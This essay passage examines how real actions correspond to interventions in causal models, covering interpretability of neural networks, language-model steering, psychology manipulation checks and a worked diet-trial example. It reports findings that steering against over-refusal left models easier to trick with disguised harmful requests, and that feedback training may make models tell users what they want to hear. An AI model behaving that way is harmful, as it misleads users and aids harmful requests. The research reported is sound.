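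Causal abstraction is a way to test such guesses. Suppose the first pair matches and the second differs, so the right answer is no. In another run, the first pair differs. If we copy "the first pair differs" from that run into the original one, the algorithm's answer becomes yes, because both pairs now differ. Researchers then make the same swap in the network, copying the activations they think carry this information, and check whether its answer also becomes yes. They repeat this for many inputs, and the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

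The test needs a rule that matches changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the standard one. A function τ translates every state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Setting some neurons to c then counts as setting the algorithm's variable V to v if

{τ(h) : the chosen neurons have the values c in h} = {states of the algorithm with V = v}

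After the change, the states still possible for the network must translate into exactly those algorithm states in which V is v. In practice, researchers first apply an alignment map, which recombines the neurons of a layer into new variables, and then swap the values of some of those variables. For the network that compares pairs, Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but that rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the variables.

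This is an interpretation in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues, but only for the algorithm. The regress they warn about ends at the neurons of a computer program, but not in a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard define carrying out a computation as a relation between two causal models, and say that any precise claim about a brain must begin by describing the brain as a causal model. A neuroscientist who passes a current through brain tissue has no program that shows which of the model's variables the current has set.

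Even where the lower level is clear, a model that passes the formal test may make wrong predictions. We can picture an example from Jørgensen and colleagues as a machine that shows a number from 1 to 4 at random, where the only possible actions fix the number. Two yes-or-no variables, "above 2" and "even", can describe the same machine. They are independent, so the model has no arrow between them. It qualifies as an abstraction under a strict definition because fixing the number corresponds to setting both variables. But suppose somebody fixes the number at 1, and we count this as setting "even" to no, as the target interpretation does. The model then predicts that the number will be above 2 half the time, although it is always 1.

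### When the map can be anything

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task is compatible with every algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it. Because the activations differ, researchers can use the map to read off whatever variable the algorithm needs. When they swap that variable, the map can turn the result back into a pattern that yields the algorithm's answer.

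They also trained such maps. On the task with two pairs, maps that only rotate the activations did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. This seems to show where the network does the computation, but the difference vanished with more flexible maps. A flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random settings. The language models' task was to complete sentences, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. Flexible maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models.

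These results resemble the circular interpretation, because training adjusts the map until the changes it labels as interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts. They are not quite the same, because Sutter and colleagues checked the maps on inputs kept out of training, and a map can fail that check. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there, none of their maps did better than about 50%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

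Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They even grant that the network carries out all those algorithms, since each map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not all of these descriptions explain the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should help us predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the simple algorithm, for example, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, we should drop the explanation. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

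This seems the right kind of reply, because it tests the algorithm on predictions that played no part in choosing the map. It leaves open which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to differ between kinds of system and task. Allowing only linear maps is a natural limit, but linear maps can mislead. No competent language model follows the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Yet in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a "variable" in a language model that behaved as if the model followed this rule.

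The map had joined two directions in activation space, one that separates men from women and one that pushes the model towards singular or plural verbs. Swapping activations along a line between them uses the gender in one sentence to change the verb in the other, although nothing in the model connects the two directions.

Nobody would believe in that rule, so it does little harm. The same thing happened with a plausible variable, the "one" that people carry when they add and the last digits come to more than nine. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a map achieved such changes in the model Llama 3.1. But when the researchers deleted the two directions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model adds without this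 variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and an algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under matching interventions does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located.

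### Making a language model more honest

Common understanding is even less help when the action is a way of training a language model. Jørgensen and colleagues consider researchers who want to make a model more honest and could use either of two methods. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The other is constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the training. It isn't obvious that these are the same intervention. Suppose that the ratings also make the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear, while the principles also make it refuse more questions. A theory about how honesty affects the quality of medical advice might then pass a test with one method and fail with the other.

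Jørgensen and colleagues contrast this case with established experimental sciences, where they think shared intuition can settle such questions. The HDL trials suggest that shared intuition is less reliable in those sciences than they think. Cardiologists found torcetrapib's side effects because they routinely measured blood pressure and blood chemistry along with the outcome they cared about, rather than through shared intuition.

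Researchers on language models are only beginning to do the equivalent. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by altering its activations while it runs. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of whether steering changes only the intended property. They evaluated steering methods meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Every method worked, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests. But the models became much easier to trick into answering disguised harmful requests, a problem the usual checks would have missed.

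The same steering can also have different effects depending on the earlier conversation. In one experiment in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering pushed a model towards treating questions as factual when there was no earlier conversation, but pushed it the other way after a conversation about chakras. If the intervention is "making the model treat questions as factual", then whether this steering counts as that intervention depends on what the user and the model have already talked about.

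Jørgensen and colleagues also worry about research in which a language model proposes experiments, a human scientist carries them out, and the language model judges whether the results refute a causal theory. Human scientists may share unwritten ideas about what it means to change only one thing, but there is less reason to expect a language model to share them. The model's judgment also depends on what the scientist chooses to report. If the report on torcetrapib had covered only HDL levels and heart attacks, a language model could not have learned from it that the drug also raised blood pressure.

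## How to state the link between actions and interventions

Anyone who judges an experiment has only the experimenters' account to go on. The most useful part is what the experimenters wrote before they had results, because nobody knew then which description of the experiment would favour which theory.

### Separating the calculation from the forecast

A paper may report that "under do(X = 1), 60% of patients recover". This could be a calculation in a model or a forecast about a clinic. The colleague, whose model gives that figure, could write three sentences instead:

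- In the model, the probability of recovery under do(X = 1) is 0.6.
- Posting the pills to every patient counts as do(X = 1).
- If the clinic posts the pills to every patient, 60% will recover.

No experiment can refute the calculation, because it concerns only the model. The forecast also depends on the decision to count posting as do(X = 1).

Notation can help too. Jørgensen and colleagues mark measured quantities with a star and leave the corresponding model variables unmarked. They also use different symbols for the distribution an action produces and the one a model predicts, so an equation between the two is a hypothesis. Dawid's regime indicator serves the same purpose if its values name actions, such as "post" and "nurse".

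### What to write down first

Before an experiment, researchers should state:

1. the actions they are considering, including what happens to any comparison group;
2. how and when they will measure each variable;
3. the interventions whose results the model is supposed to predict;
4. the rule by which an action counts as one of those interventions;
5. what else an action may change and still count;
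6. which results would make them give up the model, and which would make them give up the rule.

The first four items match the parts of Jørgensen and colleagues' framework. Side changes belong to the rule, but they should have their own entry because most excuses for a failed prediction involve them. Researchers need the last item because a failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the model or the rule is wrong.

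A causal graph does not record time, so time is easy to forget. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) discusses the graph with an arrow from aspirin to headache. If "aspirin" means a tablet at noon and "headache" means pain at one o'clock, the arrow is right. If "aspirin" means a tablet at two, the arrow should point the other way, because people take aspirin when their heads hurt. If both variables cover the whole afternoon, each may affect the other, and then no graph without loops is correct.

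Averages over time also cause problems. In another example from Reisach and colleagues, aspirin cures a headache two hours after it is taken, and a separate headache six hours after that keeps the person off work. Suppose a researcher records only the average of the two headaches. Aspirin lowers the average, and the average affects absence from work, yet aspirin has no effect on absence. Treating either headache lowers the average, but only treating the later one gets the person to work, so "lower the average headache" is ambiguous in the same way as "lower total cholesterol".

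### What epidemiologists already write down

A target trial is the trial epidemiologists would have liked to run, and they look for records that match it. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, a 2025 checklist, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask researchers to describe the treatments "in sufficient detail to allow their implementation". This may include the dose, how long patients have to start, acceptable reasons for stopping, and which other treatments they may take. Researchers who compare a drug with "usual care" have to explain what usual care would be. They also state how and when they would measure the outcome, and how they identified each part of the target trial in the records. For instance, a new prescription might stand in for assignment to a drug.

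Cashin and colleagues also want follow-up to start when a patient enters a treatment group. If researchers instead count everyone who ever took a drug as treated from diagnosis, the drug will appear to prevent deaths even if it does nothing, because a patient who started it a year after diagnosis must have survived that year.

The checklist covers actions, measurements and some side changes, but its items on the imaginary trial don't require researchers to match a treatment to an intervention in a causal model. Somebody can choose between two diets without that match, but needs it to conclude from the same records that weight affects blood pressure. Cashin and colleagues report that published studies of this kind often leave out key parts of the protocol, so even the actions often go unstated.

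### What psychologists already check

Psychologists often study a state that nobody can assign directly, such as anxiety. They do something that should produce the state and then check whether it did. For example, they can show some people a video meant to make them anxious and compare their anxiety with that of people who didn't watch it. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (2024) distinguishes checking whether the video changed anxiety from checking whether it changed only anxiety.

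That further check is the one that matters for the do-operator, and it is hard to carry out. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are typically "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. These interventions also don't fully determine their target variable, and psychologists have trouble measuring what else changed. For example, a therapist may get a patient to have fewer negative thoughts, and the patient may become less anxious, but enjoying the therapist's company may also have reduced the anxiety.

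In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024) examined a common way of making people feel that they lack control, which is to have them remember a time when they had none. These memories also differed from memories of being in control in other ways, such as how emotional they were. Earlier experiments with such memories had suggested that people who lack control turn to superstition, conspiracy theories or a controlling God, but several attempts to replicate the findings failed. Bukowski and colleagues think one reason may be that researchers understand so little about what they are manipulating. They cite a review of 348 manipulations in social psychology, only a third of which included a check.

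The dispute over ego depletion shows how long such questions can stay open. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just resisted a temptation do worse on the next task that requires self-control. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, report that a replication by many laboratories found almost no effect, and that nobody had validated the tasks psychologists use to deplete self-control. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* discusses a multisite replication in which the manipulation only partly worked. Critics objected, and several reanalyses reached different conclusions. The article adjusts for the partial failure with a method related to the one for drug-trial patients who fell back on their habits, and still finds no effect. But that method assumes that the task affects later performance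 only through depletion, which is false if the task is fat-handed.

Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, point out that a successful manipulation check doesn't rule out other explanations, since a video that raises anxiety may also make people angry. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* raises concerns about obtrusive questions between the treatment and the outcome. Because answering these questions is part of what participants experience, researchers should either include the questions in their description of the action or ask a separate group beforehand.

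### Does losing weight lower blood pressure?

Here is a claim in its bare form, with invented numbers:

*Lowering body weight lowers blood pressure. Among obese adults, the average systolic pressure (the higher figure in a reading) under do(weight = w kg) is w + 40 mm Hg.*

The model therefore gives 140 mm Hg at 100 kg and 132 at 92 kg. To test it, researchers randomly divide 1,200 adults, who weigh 100 kg on average, into three equal groups. For six months, everyone eats meals that the researchers deliver. One group gets its usual portions and stays at 100 kg on average. Another gets small portions and ends up at 92 kg. The third gets its usual portions and a pill that keeps the gut from absorbing some of the fat, and ends up at 96 kg.

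| | Average weight | Pressure in the model | Pressure in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual portions | 100 kg | 140 | 140 |
| Small portions | 92 kg | 132 | 138 |
| Fat-blocking pill | 96 kg | 136 | 139 |

If readings vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 mm Hg, chance will seldom move the difference between two groups by more than about 1.7, which is too little to explain discrepancies of 6 and 3.

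A defender of the bare claim can still explain the trial's results by saying that small portions leave people hungry and tense, which raises their blood pressure, and that the pill upsets their stomachs, which may do the same. Neither was then an intervention on weight alone. In the model, the defender also replaces the rule for blood pressure, with w + 46 for small portions and w + 43 for the pill, and the model then fits the trial exactly. If pressure in the small-portions group had fallen to 120, a rule of w + 28 would have fitted just as well. Pearl attributes any benefit beyond what do(x) predicts to side effects, but that assumes the figure for do(x) is correct, which is what the trial was supposed to test.

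The researchers could instead have filled in every item before the trial:

| What to state | In the weight trial |
|---|---|
| Actions | Six months of delivered meals, with usual portions, small portions, or usual portions and the pill. Groups without the pill take a dummy. The kitchen adds salt to the small portions so that every group gets the same amount. |
| Measurements and times | Weight on waking in week 24. Systolic pressure, seated, averaged over three mornings in week 26. |
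| Interventions the model covers | Any new rule for weight that brings a group's average to between 85 and 99 kg. The predicted average pressure is the average weight plus 40. |
| Rule | Small portions and the pill each count as the intervention that gives weight the distribution found in that group in week 24, if the group stays within the limits on side changes. The researchers decide this before anyone sees the blood pressures. |
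| Side changes | Allowed: hunger, tension, stomach upsets, better sleep. Not allowed: a difference from the usual-portions group of more than 0.5 g of salt or 500 steps a day, or more than 2% of the group starting blood pressure drugs. |
| Results that count against the claim | Listed in the next table. |

The model also makes a prediction for do(weight = 92), which sets everybody's weight to exactly 92 kg. No diet does that, so neither treatment counts as do(weight = 92). Pearl gives a formula for treatments that affect the outcome only through X, if no hidden factor affects both X and the outcome. Here X is weight. For each weight w, the formula multiplies the average pressure under do(weight = w) by the share of people who reach w, then adds the results. If half the group reached 84 kg and the other half stayed at 100, the prediction would be (124 + 140) / 2 = 132. Because pressure changes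 in a straight line with weight in this model, the prediction depends only on the group's average weight.

The researchers weigh people before they measure blood pressure because a worrying reading may lead someone to lose weight. They allow sleep to improve because any fall in blood pressure that comes from sleeping better at a lower weight is part of the effect of weight. They allow hunger and tension because they assume these have little effect on blood pressure. Researchers unwilling to assume this could limit hunger and tension too, but they would have to set the limits before the trial.

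Suppose both treated groups stay within the limits. Small portions and the pill then count as interventions on weight, and the claim implies average pressures of 132 and 136. The trial found 138 and 139, and nobody can blame hunger or upset stomachs, because the researchers had accepted both in advance. The claim is false. They had also agreed on what to give up in each case:

| Small portions | Pill | Within the limits? | What the researchers conclude |
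|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 136 | Both groups | The claim has passed. |
| 138 | 139 | Both groups | The model's figure of 1 mm Hg per kilogram is wrong. |
| 132 | 139 | Both groups | The rule is wrong, because it treats actions with different effects as the same kind of intervention. |
| 132 | 136 | Only the pill group; the other ate 2 g less salt a day | Only the pill has tested the model. |

With 138 and 139, pressure fell by a quarter of a millimetre per kilogram in both groups. Somebody could still suggest that an unlisted side change cancelled most of the benefit. But it would have to cancel three quarters of the benefit both in people who ate less and in people who absorbed less, so a mistake in the model is the better explanation. The critic would also be making a new claim, with a longer list of side changes, for someone else to test.

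With 132 and 139, the researchers could restrict the rule to small portions, or they could conclude that weight is the wrong variable. Separate variables for fat and other tissue might work better. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* similarly concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause of heart disease.

The case with too little salt shows that the rule isn't circular. Pressure in the small-portions group exactly matched the model's prediction, but the researchers still can't count the match as a success, because cutting salt may have lowered the pressure. Sofia would have accepted such a result without asking what caused it.

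### What explicitness costs

No list of side changes can be complete. The delivered meals may spare people a daily walk to the shops, which the step count would detect, or an argument about who cooks, which nothing on the list would detect. The claim is still testable if the list specifies how to treat changes it leaves out. In this trial, an unlisted change doesn't disqualify an action, so a good model may fail because of a change nobody thought of.

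When that happens, researchers can add the missing item and try again. Eronen and Bringmann describe scientists refining their concepts this way, using each version to find its faults. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who pioneered the study of memory in the 1880s, treated memory as a single thing. Later psychologists split it into several kinds and are still revising the divisions. Eronen and Bringmann add that psychologists don't usually refine their concepts this way.

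A more serious worry is that a detailed claim covers fewer cases. For example, a claim about small portions and one pill doesn't apply to surgery. Trafimow, in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, similarly objects that checks can make results less general. He also warns that they cost money and can turn a researcher's success into a failure, though for readers the last point is a reason to want checks.

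Researchers can keep a claim general by writing a general rule for which treatments count, such as any treatment that lowers weight and stays within the limits on salt, exercise and drugs. They could then still use results from one treatment to predict another's, which is what Pearl wants from do(x). If they revise their figure to 0.25 mm Hg per kilogram, for example, they can predict that a new drug that takes off 6 kg within the limits will lower blood pressure by 1.5 mm Hg. The prediction fails if the drug also affects blood pressure in some other way, but so would a prediction from the bare claim. A general rule is riskier than a narrow one because results from any treatment that meets it can refute the claim.

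Finally, much good science leaves the link unstated, as Jørgensen and colleagues accept. Calder, Brendl and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing Constructs from Variables in Designing Research*, go further and reject the idea that researchers must match each theoretical concept to a variable to support a theory. They recommend asking which theory best explains the results. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is faulty or a side effect was overlooked, and I used it in the argument about the quarter of a millimetre. But it works poorly if defenders of a theory can invent a new side effect for each bad result. They need evidence for the side effect apart from the failed prediction, such as the blood pressure readings in the torcetrapib trial.

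Specialists who really share an understanding lose little by writing it down, since most of it is already in the protocol. The two doctors at the clinic thought they agreed on what "giving everyone the drug" meant. Trying to write it down would have made them decide whether the nurses could talk to patients about exercise.
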